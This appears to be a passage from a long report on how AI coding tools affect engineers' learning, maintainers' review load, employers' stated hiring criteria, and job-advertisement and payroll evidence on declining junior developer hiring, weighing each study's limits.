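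Watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw that people without AI made more mistakes, a median of three errors against one. Many of these errors concerned the ideas the quiz tested, so fixing them probably taught people how Trio works. The researchers also sorted 24 of the AI users by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
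| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and check faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. Still, those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, which suggests that people can use AI and still learn.

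The experiment is relevant to experienced engineers because more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had been coding for three years or less. The average score was lower with AI at every level of experience, though the groups are too small to compare the gaps. Experience did not prevent the loss, probably because everyone was new to Trio.

An experienced engineer is in the same position when she starts using an unfamiliar framework or joins a new project. The specialists in Quispe and Xu's data began shipping code in new languages after adopting Claude Code. They may therefore know less about those languages than their output suggests.

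The experiment does not show that AI erodes what an engineer already knows. It also can't show whether the gap would last, or whether the AI users would catch up the first time they had trouble with Trio at work, because it tested people within the hour on a library they had no reason to remember. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they leave people less to do, but the experiment did not include agents.

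### Sound code that few people understand

Even if AI-written code is no harder to extend, it can add to experts' work, partly because there are more changes to review. Suppose four maintainers divide a project's reviews equally, each change takes one of them an hour, and contributors send 100 changes a month. Each maintainer spends 25 hours a month on reviews. If AI raises the number of changes to 140 and their quality stays the same, each maintainer spends 35 hours. An experiment like Borg and colleagues' would correctly find no penalty per change, but each maintainer would have ten fewer hours for their own code. At the company with the doubling target, the load per reviewer doubled while reverts and later fixes stayed flat.

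AI-generated reports, like AI-written code, can add to maintainers' work. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for finding security faults. Xu and colleagues describe how such reports had taken up reviewers' attention without giving them anything to act on.

The other reason is that people find it easier to change code they already know. In *Echoes of AI*, everyone in the second group was new to the code, whether or not its author had used AI. This design tests the code fairly, but it removes any effect of what the author learned by writing it. In a real team, the author often makes the next change or explains the code to whoever does.

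The hypothetical maintainer in the earlier example needed 45 minutes to do a task by hand because she knew the project, while a newcomer needed 120. If she has an agent write a new part and barely reads it, she may be closer to a newcomer the next time that part needs work, and the change would take her longer even if the code were as clear as her own. If her colleagues do the same, questions will go to the few people who still understand the whole system.

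AI may also reduce this problem. Several experienced developers in *Echoes of AI* who had little recent practice with Java praised the assistants for helping them get to know it. In that study, the people who extended the code could not use AI, whereas He and colleagues cite a figure of over 70% of developers using it daily in 2026. Forgetting how code works matters less when an agent can explain it, although the agent can't supply the reasons for a design if nobody wrote them down.

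Borg and colleagues use the term *cognitive debt* for mental effort that people avoid now, which leaves them understanding less later. They advise teams to decide which parts of a system people must continue to understand, and to track code that received little human attention. They compare this to pilots occasionally landing by hand to stay in practice. The advice is sensible, but the experiment they cite for cognitive debt was on 54 people writing essays, so it is weak evidence about software teams.

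## What firms say about AI and whom they hire

Someone still has to direct coding agents and check their work, and employers choose who that is. Chen and Stratton's employment figures count people, so they can't show whether hiring criteria have changed. Several organisations have surveyed employers about AI and staffing, but most asked only about how many people they employ, so an employer that answered "no change" may still have changed its hiring criteria.

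### Surveys by the Federal Reserve banks

In the last week of October 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked 95 firms in Delaware, southern New Jersey and much of Pennsylvania whether they used AI. The 48 that used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, also reported how it had affected their need for workers.

| Effect on the need for workers | Share of generative AI users | Approximate number of firms |
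|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 70% | 33 |
| Changed the type of worker but not the number | 17% | 8 |
| Reduced it | 8% | 4 |
| Increased it | 2% | 1 |

Only the 17% figure is about the kind of person a firm wants to hire, and it represents about eight of 48 firms, drawn from all industries. For example, a construction company that now looks for office staff who can use a chatbot would be included. If the 48 firms were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 30%.

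The 17% could also be too low, because each firm seems to have given only one answer. A firm that needed fewer workers and also a different type would have been counted only as needing fewer. If all five firms whose need rose or fell also wanted a different type of worker, the share would be 27%.

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. In the previous six months, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI. The share of service firms was up from 40% a year earlier. The bank reports staffing changes as percentages of only the firms that use AI. The next table converts these into shares of all service firms.

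| Response to AI in the past six months | Service firms that use AI | All service firms |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained workers | Just over a third | About 21% |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | 15% | About 9% |
| Hired more workers | 13% | About 8% |
| Laid off workers | 4% | About 2% |

The bank counted firms, not jobs, so its survey doesn't show whether the extra hires nearly make up for the missing ones. For example, if 15 out of 100 firms each left 20 posts unfilled and 13 each hired two people to set up AI tools, the shares would match the survey, but the firms would have made 300 fewer hires and only 26 more. The new hires may also have quite different skills from the people the firms did not hire, but the bank did not report on that.

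Most of these firms use AI lightly. At the median service firm that has adopted AI, 17% of workers use it. Three-quarters of service firms called their investment in AI minimal to modest. Software teams that use agents every day use AI much more heavily, so the survey is weak evidence about engineers.

### How the question changes the answer

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, surveyed more than 700 finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives reported that AI had hardly affected their headcount in 2025, and they expected little effect in 2026, though large companies expected to cut employment by 0.8%. But they expected to employ a smaller share of routine clerical workers and a larger share of skilled technical workers by 2028. If they are right, total employment could stay flat while demand for engineers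 rises.

In May 2026, the St. Louis Fed asked firms how they expected AI to affect staffing over the coming year. According to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, 49% expected no noticeable effect, nearly 20% expected a slight reduction and 18% expected to need different skills but the same number of people. The 18% is close to the Philadelphia Fed's 17%, but it is a forecast, and the St. Louis Fed did not publish the number of respondents.

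The share was much larger when employers were asked a broader question. In a poll of 750 small-business owners and operators for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, also reported by TechInformed, 65% of employers that used AI said it had influenced their hiring or personnel decisions. An owner who used a chatbot to sort applications could truthfully say yes even if she would have hired the same person without it.

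Results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI, only two described someone losing a job, and ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Of the companies hiring less, most expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third left posts empty when people resigned.

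The two-thirds figure is more than four times the New York Fed's 15%. Anthropic's customers probably use AI more heavily than the typical firm in New York, and an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a form. Anthropic also profits when companies believe that Claude saves labour. Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", which seems right.

Some of these companies had changed the kind of person they hired. One decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's data themselves with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn to question the results by writing and defending such queries.

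### Surveys of engineering leaders

Karat's *AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable* (2026), a press release from October, reports that 90% of US technology leaders are using AI to raise output without cutting engineers. The survey covered 150 engineering leaders in the United States and China, so the US figure is based on fewer than 150 people. Karat sells technical interviews, so it benefits when companies keep hiring engineers and worry about choosing the right ones.

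Even if the figure is accurate, it measures headcount. Karat's summary of the same research, the *2026-27 AI Workforce Transformation Report*, also reports that engineering teams are becoming more senior. A leader who replaced five departing juniors with five senior engineers would still be counted in the 90%.

LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026) covers 600 people who answered in March and April. Each chose the main way AI was affecting their approach to engineering talent:

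| Main effect of AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Training existing engineers to work with AI | 49% |
| Expecting more output from teams | 18% |
| Rethinking hiring profiles and required skills | 12% |
| No significant change yet | 12% |
| Redefining career progression | 6% |
| Supporting junior engineers' development | 4% |

The 12% of companies that were mainly rethinking whom to hire are a minimum, because a company that retrains its staff and also rewrites its interviews would appear only in the first row. Another 12% reported no significant change, which is a better guide to how many had done nothing. Some companies may train their staff and hire as before, so they would belong to neither group.

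In one LeadDev survey, 8% of respondents said AI had reduced their headcount in 2025, and 21% expected it to do so in 2026. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey of 591 engineering leaders, found that 62% expected companies to hire fewer junior engineers. In the 2025 edition, 18% expected fewer junior hires and 10% expected fewer senior ones, but only over the next 12 months, which may partly explain why the junior figure was lower that year.

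The clearest evidence that AI can change hiring criteria without changing hiring numbers comes from Refactoring, a newsletter for engineering managers. *The State of AI Adoption in Engineering Teams* (Rossi, 2025) is based on 435 responses from readers, many in free text. About 29% reported that AI had changed their hiring, usually by slowing it, while 73.2% said it had changed the skills they look for, most often towards broad abilities such as system design and away from expertise in a particular language or framework.

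If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% reported no change in hiring but a change in skills (73.2% minus 29%). The hiring result alone would suggest that AI had not affected hiring at most companies.

The survey's respondents were newsletter readers who filled in a long form about AI, so they are probably more interested in it than most. Of these, 52% were engineers without management duties, some of whom may have little say in hiring. Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, paid for part of the work. Refactoring considers the hiring figures inconclusive because many of the companies that slowed hiring seemed to be acting cautiously while unsure which roles and skills they would need.

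Few employers have written down the new requirements. In 2026, Augment Code surveyed 219 engineering leaders whose companies were reorganising around AI. It reports in *AI changed software development. Nobody agrees on the rules now* (2026) that AI generated 48% of their code, but only 19 of the leaders (9%) had updated their definitions of engineering roles. A manager can look for different skills while using an old job description, so outsiders may not learn of the change until much later.

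### What named employers want

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in January that his team now hired mostly generalists because the model can fill in the details that specialists used to know (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). At a conference in June, he said "we like generalists, because they have context across more than just engineering", and gave examples such as people who combine engineering and design, or data science and design (Burleigh, 2026, *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*).

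Cherny's other two preferences were for people with little ego and people who drop an idea when customers prove it wrong, but employers wanted both long before AI could write code. Only the preference for generalists is plausibly an effect of AI, but Cherny leads a team whose product sells better if companies believe AI can handle the details.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a company-wide study published by Anthropic, found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical domain expertise and implementation. Junior positions had also become a smaller share of technical hiring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that the entry-level share of technical hires has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025.

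The junior share of a company's hires can fall even if it hires more juniors. If a company hires 100 engineers, including 30 juniors, and later hires 400, including 36 juniors, the junior share falls from 30% to 9% although it hired six more juniors. The fall does mean that the typical new engineer is more senior than before. Anthropic attributes the fall in its own junior share to AI, but researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind its report and the report's framing, as the company was approaching a possible stock market listing. Few other employers use agents as much, so Anthropic's hiring could be an early sign of what others will do or simply unusual.

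Augment Code has written its criteria down. Ding, Sablan and colleagues (2026), in *How we hire AI-native engineers now*, list six things the company assesses:

- product taste, or judging whether the team is building the right thing
- judgement about systems and architecture
- skill in getting useful work out of agents
- communication and collaboration
- ownership of results
- speed of learning

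Augment no longer lists raw coding ability, once its first hiring requirement, as a separate item. Its interviewers now check, for example, whether a candidate can clarify a vague problem quickly, notice design risks early, and direct and check work done by AI. The company still hires people early in their careers and judges them mainly on how fast they learn. Augment has a commercial reason to promote this view of engineering, but its account is more useful than most because it describes what interviewers look for.

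In *AI skills are redefining what makes a great developer*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the writer reports having several times chosen a new graduate who knew AI well over an experienced developer who still worked "2022-style". The writer adds that the best developers they know are not recent graduates, so experience still helps those who have also learned to use the tools.

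Some company announcements about AI and hiring are mainly publicity. In *AI Coding Agents Are Changing What “Hireable” Means*, a technology worker describes reading in Business Insider that one company had dropped all its traditional coding questions. The writer's first reaction was that most such stories are "branding with good timing" and present one company's change as an industry trend. Companies that have changed nothing have no news to announce, so public statements will make change look more common than it is.

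That may be why it is hard to find a named firm that says its criteria are unchanged, though some executives come close. Sebastian Enderlein, chief technology officer of the translation company DeepL, says in Northzone's *Operator Group Chat* that AI has made code much easier to write but "hasn't lowered the bar for engineering judgment". At Ashby, which makes recruiting software, AI has written more than half of new code since August 2025. Colin Howe, Ashby's head of engineering for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, tells engineers in *AI, Ashby Engineering, and the Future* (Howe, 2026), "Your value as an engineer was always weighted in your judgment."

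Neither man is describing a hiring policy. Howe also writes that judgement is becoming more important. Augment and Ashby both prize judgement, but Augment presents it as part of a new set of criteria and Ashby as what mattered all along. Two such companies could give opposite answers when asked whether AI had changed their criteria, and still choose the same candidate.

### Interviews without AI

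Firms' interviews have changed less than their stated hiring preferences. *The human + AI workforce transformation is here* (Hanrahan, 2025) summarises Karat's survey of 400 engineering leaders in the United States, India and China. More than 60% of companies still barred AI from technical interviews, fewer than 30% were updating interview content, and 27% were training interviewers to assess how candidates solve problems with AI. Karat was promoting interviews that allow AI, so it benefits if other companies' practices look outdated.

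Only a few applicants' accounts are available from spring 2026, but they agree with Karat's. In CNN's *AI is changing this job so fast*, software developer David Barajas told Eadicicco that he had been to five or six interviews in as many months or a little longer, and that none of the interviewers had asked how he used AI tools. They told him at the start not to use them, and he has had to share his screen to prove he wasn't. Sujata Sridharan, an engineer with about ten years' experience, was also given mostly traditional tests.

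Other employers have begun to let applicants use AI, and some start-ups have tried inviting candidates to work on site for half a day. Interviewers also now ask applicants at all levels about trade-offs, where they once asked mostly senior candidates. Sridharan found that even in the tests that allow AI, it is meant to replace writing code, whereas in her work she normally uses it to think problems through.

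A company may have good reasons to keep AI out of its interviews, so keeping an old test can be a deliberate choice about hiring criteria. Some of Refactoring's respondents wanted to screen out candidates who relied on AI too much, and an engineer who cannot read code unaided will struggle to check an agent's code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had an assistant write all their code did badly on questions they had to answer without it.

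Companies may also ban AI in hiring out of habit, without having reviewed the policy. Take-home exercises are a particular problem because AI can now solve most of them, as David Lau of OpenAI points out in Karat's summary. If an employer forbids AI but cannot tell whether a candidate used it, the exercise no longer reliably shows what the candidate can do without it.

### Why the answers may mislead

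Senior executives know how many people their firms employ, but few of them sit in on technical interviews. They may also misjudge AI's effects on matters they do follow. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the gain was much smaller when the researchers calculated it from the executives' own answers about how AI had changed revenue and staffing. The researchers think that revenue takes time to catch up, which is plausible. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

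Questions about hiring require the same sort of guess. To report hiring "fewer workers than otherwise", a manager has to estimate how many the firm would have hired without AI, which depends on how interest rates and sales would have affected the budget. Refactoring had this problem in its survey when it tried to separate headcount cuts caused by AI from those that a weak market would have caused anyway.

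Firms that want their engineers to adopt AI also have reason to reassure them. In LeadDev's leadership survey, 46% of respondents were more worried about their job security than a year earlier. Neely notes that a hiring freeze, unlike redundancies, needs no announcement or consultation. A company can therefore truthfully tell its staff that nobody has lost their job to AI, even if it has stopped hiring junior engineers.

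With investors, firms can have the opposite incentive. Neely quotes ServiceNow's finance chief telling investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Blaming AI for job cuts can also make a struggling company look modern. Companies named AI more often than any other reason for the job cuts they announced in April 2026, according to a firm cited in Eadicicco's report, but the count doesn't show whether those reasons were true.

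Firms have tended to expect more AI-related job cuts than they later reported. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's surveys expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14% said that it had. In the New York Fed's surveys, 13% of service firms expected in August 2025 that AI would lead to layoffs within six months, but a year later only 4% of those using AI reported any in the previous six months. The periods don't match exactly, but both comparisons suggest that LeadDev's figure of 21% of respondents expecting AI to reduce headcount in 2026 is also too high.

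Delay has the opposite effect, because a company that reports no change today may not have made one yet. One employer in Eadicicco's report advertised for an engineer who knew Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, but dropped the requirement three weeks later because AI can easily translate code from other languages. If surveyed in the first week, that employer could truthfully have said that AI had not changed its hiring criteria.

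## What job advertisements show about whom firms hire

Job advertisements record what employers asked for at the time, so they don't depend on executives' memories or the wording of a survey. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used millions of US advertisements to study how requirements for software developers changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Junior openings fell faster than senior ones, and employers asked for slightly more experience on average.

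### Fewer openings for juniors

The advertisements come from Lightcast, a company that collects nearly all the vacancies US employers post online. Westby and colleagues count an advertisement as junior if it requires three years of experience or less and as senior if it requires four or more. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups over the 12 months before ChatGPT's release and the 12 months after.

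Junior advertisements fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The two had followed similar paths before November 2022, which supports the parallel trends assumption, and the gap opened almost immediately afterwards. But software advertisements of every kind were falling sharply at the time. The next table gives approximate counts for each of two months, calculated from the shares that Westby and colleagues report for job titles with at least five advertisements in the same urban area.

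| Experience required | October 2022 | October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or less | 9,190 | 2,740 | −70% |
| Four years or more | 22,550 | 9,630 | −57% |
| None stated | 13,730 | 6,550 | −52% |
| All software advertisements | 45,470 | 18,920 | −58% |

Between these two months, junior advertisements fell by about 30% relative to senior ones. The main estimate is lower, probably because it compares whole years and averages over thousands of small groups, each covering one job title in one urban area in one month. Even using the 30% figure, about four-fifths of the drop in junior advertisements would still have happened if they had fallen only as fast as senior ones.

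Around a third of the advertisements state no experience requirement, so leaving them out could distort the comparison. Westby and colleagues trained a program to classify these as junior or senior. It was right 74% of the time in tests on advertisements that did state a requirement, and including the advertisements it classified did not change the result.

The researchers also checked whether the whole technology sector had stopped recruiting beginners. The relative fall in junior advertisements was 11% to 13% larger for software developers than for other computing and mathematical jobs, where the same estimates imply a relative fall of about 14%. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 25% for software, but the main estimate is 14% to 15%, so the size of the software-specific part is uncertain.

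Advertisements for junior and senior mechanical engineers did not clearly diverge. Westby and colleagues chose that occupation because it needs similar education but involves more hands-on work that AI can't do. The contrast fits their explanation, but it would also fit the end of a technology boom that had never reached mechanical engineering.

### Four more months of experience

The average software job advertisement asked for 5.30 years of experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 a year later, a rise of about four months. The average could rise because employers ask for more experience under the same job titles, or because a larger share of advertisements are for titles that already required more.

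| | First title | Second title | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| Both titles ask for a year more | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Only the second title survives | No advertisements | 3 years | 3 years |

The average rises to three years in both cases. In the first, the employer asks more of applicants for the same job titles. In the second, the requirement for each title stays the same, but a larger share of the advertisements are for the more demanding title.

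Westby and colleagues calculated what the average requirement would have been if only the requirements for each job title had changed, and then if only the mix of titles had changed. The average rose by about 0.35 years in the first case and 0.01 in the second. (These don't add up exactly to the total rise of 0.34 because both things changed at once.) Nearly all the increase therefore happened within job titles, and the researchers conclude that employers raised their requirements for similar jobs.

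The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a title like "Software Engineer" can describe a beginner or someone with ten years' experience. If a company advertises ten jobs under that title, five asking for one year of experience and five asking for five years, and then drops the five junior ones, the title's average rises from three years to five. The calculation counts this as a change within the title, although the requirements for the remaining jobs haven't changed.

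The fall in junior advertisements was large enough to explain most of the rise in average experience required. Junior advertisements went from about 29% to 22% of those that stated a requirement. If they asked for two years on average, senior ones must have asked for about 6.6 to give the overall average of 5.30. The smaller junior share alone would add about 0.3 years. But an employer who raises a requirement from three years to four also turns a junior advertisement into a senior one, so the data can't show whether employers dropped junior jobs or asked for more experience in them. Either way, fewer advertisements under the same titles were open to someone with three years' experience or less.

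Employers may also ask for more because they have more applicants to choose from. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers raised their requirements when many people were looking for work and lowered them when workers became scarce. A rise that began as software hiring collapsed could therefore reverse if workers became scarce again.

### What employers still wanted from juniors

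Westby and colleagues tested whether AI skills had protected junior openings. For each of the 100 most common skills, they calculated what share of the advertisements naming it were for junior jobs. They then extended the trend from the year before ChatGPT's release to predict that share for November 2023.

| Skill named in the advertisement | Predicted junior share | Actual junior share | Difference in percentage points |
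|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 13.1% | 16.7% | +3.6 |
| Attention to detail | 23.2% | 25.2% | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27.8% | 14.3% | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 33.5% | 16.8% | −16.7 |

The researchers conclude that the remaining junior jobs shifted towards skills that complement AI. The gains in problem solving and attention to detail are small, and they depend on extending a one-year trend by another year. This method can be very misleading, as with interpersonal communication, the skill with the largest gain. Its junior share had been falling so fast that the trend predicted 0% by November 2023, so the actual 20.9% looks like a huge gain.

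The evidence on AI skills is stronger. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior advertisements that asked for at least one AI skill fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. (The paper gives 86.1% and 10.3% because it divides by the later counts.) But the paper's list of 110 AI skills mostly covers building AI systems, such as knowing the machine-learning library PyTorch. It doesn't include using Copilot or a coding agent, so the study can't show whether employers wanted juniors who could work with AI tools.

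For *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of job tasks. They found that at firms that had adopted generative AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements after 2023, but not in senior ones. There was little sign that juniors were getting senior tasks instead. The study covers all kinds of jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

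### The recovery since 2025

The main estimates from Westby and colleagues end in October 2023, before employers had coding agents. More recent figures come from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed. US advertisements for software development jobs rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%.

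By February 2025, advertisements for software jobs had fallen to about 37% below their February 2020 level. They later recovered to 27.5% below it, regaining roughly a quarter of the loss, while advertisements for all jobs were back at their pre-pandemic level.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%. An advertisement for a senior AI engineer counts towards both. Indeed interprets this as growing demand for experienced people who can work with AI. That may be right, but the 71% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of software advertisements were already senior. If about 70% were, the increase barely changed the mix. By Westby and colleagues' definition, 78% of the advertisements that stated a requirement were senior in October 2023, though Indeed may define senior roles differently.

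The 37% is clearer evidence of a change in what employers want, since few software jobs mentioned AI in their titles a few years ago. Some of it may still reflect employers adding "AI" to the titles of jobs that have hardly changed.

Indeed also compared occupations by how much AI could change them. The most exposed occupations lost the most advertisements between May 2022 and May 2026, but gained the most in the final year. Indeed notes that the recovery in software coincided with the arrival of coding agents, but warns that this doesn't prove a connection.

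### Advertisements across all occupations

Liu and Webber (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found no sign in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* that AI had reduced job advertising overall. They followed about a million firms in the Lightcast data from September 2023 to November 2025, using two measures of AI adoption: how many businesses in an industry told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and whether a firm had asked for AI skills in an earlier advertisement. Neither measure predicted fewer advertisements later, and most estimates were slightly positive.

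This doesn't contradict the finding about junior developers, because Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's advertisements together. They say that any large loss in some occupations must have been balanced by gains in others. Their data also start ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they miss most of the year in which Westby and colleagues measured the junior decline.

Dodini and Smith do find losses in particular occupations in the Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. They compared occupations within the same industry in Texas, using Anthropic's data on which tasks people hand over to Claude. Where AI could automate 10 percentage points more of an occupation's tasks, advertisements for that occupation had fallen about 8% further by early 2025. The national figures were similar. Firms that existed before ChatGPT cut advertisements by about as much, so the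 decline doesn't come mainly from new companies that need fewer people.

The New York Fed also used Lightcast's advertisements and a measure from Anthropic, but reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on its Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that advertisements for AI-exposed occupations began falling behind those for other occupations before ChatGPT came out, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior workers moved broadly in parallel.

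That last result is harder to reconcile with Westby and colleagues' findings. The New York Fed pooled all highly exposed occupations, so the average could hide a decline among junior developers. But software is among the most exposed occupations, and Westby and colleagues' estimates imply that juniors lost ground in other computing jobs too, so the pooled figures should show some decline. The New York Fed also used Lightcast's own labels for junior and senior jobs instead of a cut-off at three years, so the junior decline in software advertisements may depend partly on how researchers define a junior job.

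### Payrolls and résumés

Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to whom firms hire. An employer may fill several posts from one advertisement or none, and may hire someone with two years' experience after asking for four. Generative AI can make advertisements less reliable still if it makes them so easy to write that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling. Payroll records and résumés show who got the jobs.

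*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

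Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and overall employment at these firms kept growing. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of payroll data, showed large falls in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that total programmer employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly.

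Age is only a rough guide to experience, since a 35-year-old who has just changed careers may be a beginner. ADP's clients also differ from US employers overall. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the jobs most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, so it matters less for conclusions about software.

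Hosseini and Lichtinger measured experience by job level, using online résumés from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Employment in entry-level and junior positions at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before, but junior hiring fell by more.

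This comes closer to testing the effect of AI than the payroll comparison does, because it links the decline to firms that took steps to adopt AI. The definition misses firms that posted no such advertisement but whose staff use AI tools, which would probably make the measured effect too small. But adopters average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and more than half of them are in professional services or information, so they may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

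### The end of the hiring boom and other causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT as technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom, and eight months after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. The cutbacks and higher rates would have reduced hiring in 2023 even without AI.

A fall in hiring can hurt junior engineers even if employers have no bias against them. Suppose a company with 100 engineers normally loses 15 a year and replaces them. If other companies stop hiring and only eight engineers leave, it needs only eight replacements. Its current engineers keep their jobs, but people looking for their first job compete for about half as many openings. Employment would then fall mostly among young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap they found, but they argue that firms cut hiring of young people in jobs exposed to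 AI by more than was needed to keep those groups at a steady size.

The boom also accounts for part of the fall. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and this relative measure has since fallen by 30 points. It was roughly back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and is now 17 points below it.

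Interest rates seem to explain less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. After they accounted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 18 points. Their measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at AI adopters did not respond differently to unexpected rate changes. The gap in the payroll data has also kept widening since rates stabilised and began to fall.

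Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll data to compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved, from 18 points to 9. Employers may have become less willing to hire young graduates for reasons other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two figures as a range.

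The evidence on remote work conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found barely changes when they account for remote work. They also report that other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found a much weaker link between AI and junior hiring after accounting for it.

The timing suggests that AI matters more for recent years than for 2023. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) added controls for changes in each firm's overall employment and found that the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. Other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Similar estimates in their August revision pointed the same way but were sensitive to how they prepared the data. Junior software advertisements, by contrast, fell behind almost as soon as ChatGPT came out,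 when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. Their data can't test this, and they note that the decline could prove temporary if those firms expected too much.

Most of these checks test whether AI explains the pattern across the whole economy, not why companies hire fewer junior developers. For example, a US tax change in 2022 stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dismiss this as the main explanation because the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. That shows young people lost ground in other jobs exposed to AI, but not how much the tax change reduced the hiring of developers. In their February note, the same researchers attribute the steep fall in young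 developers' employment to "various factors".
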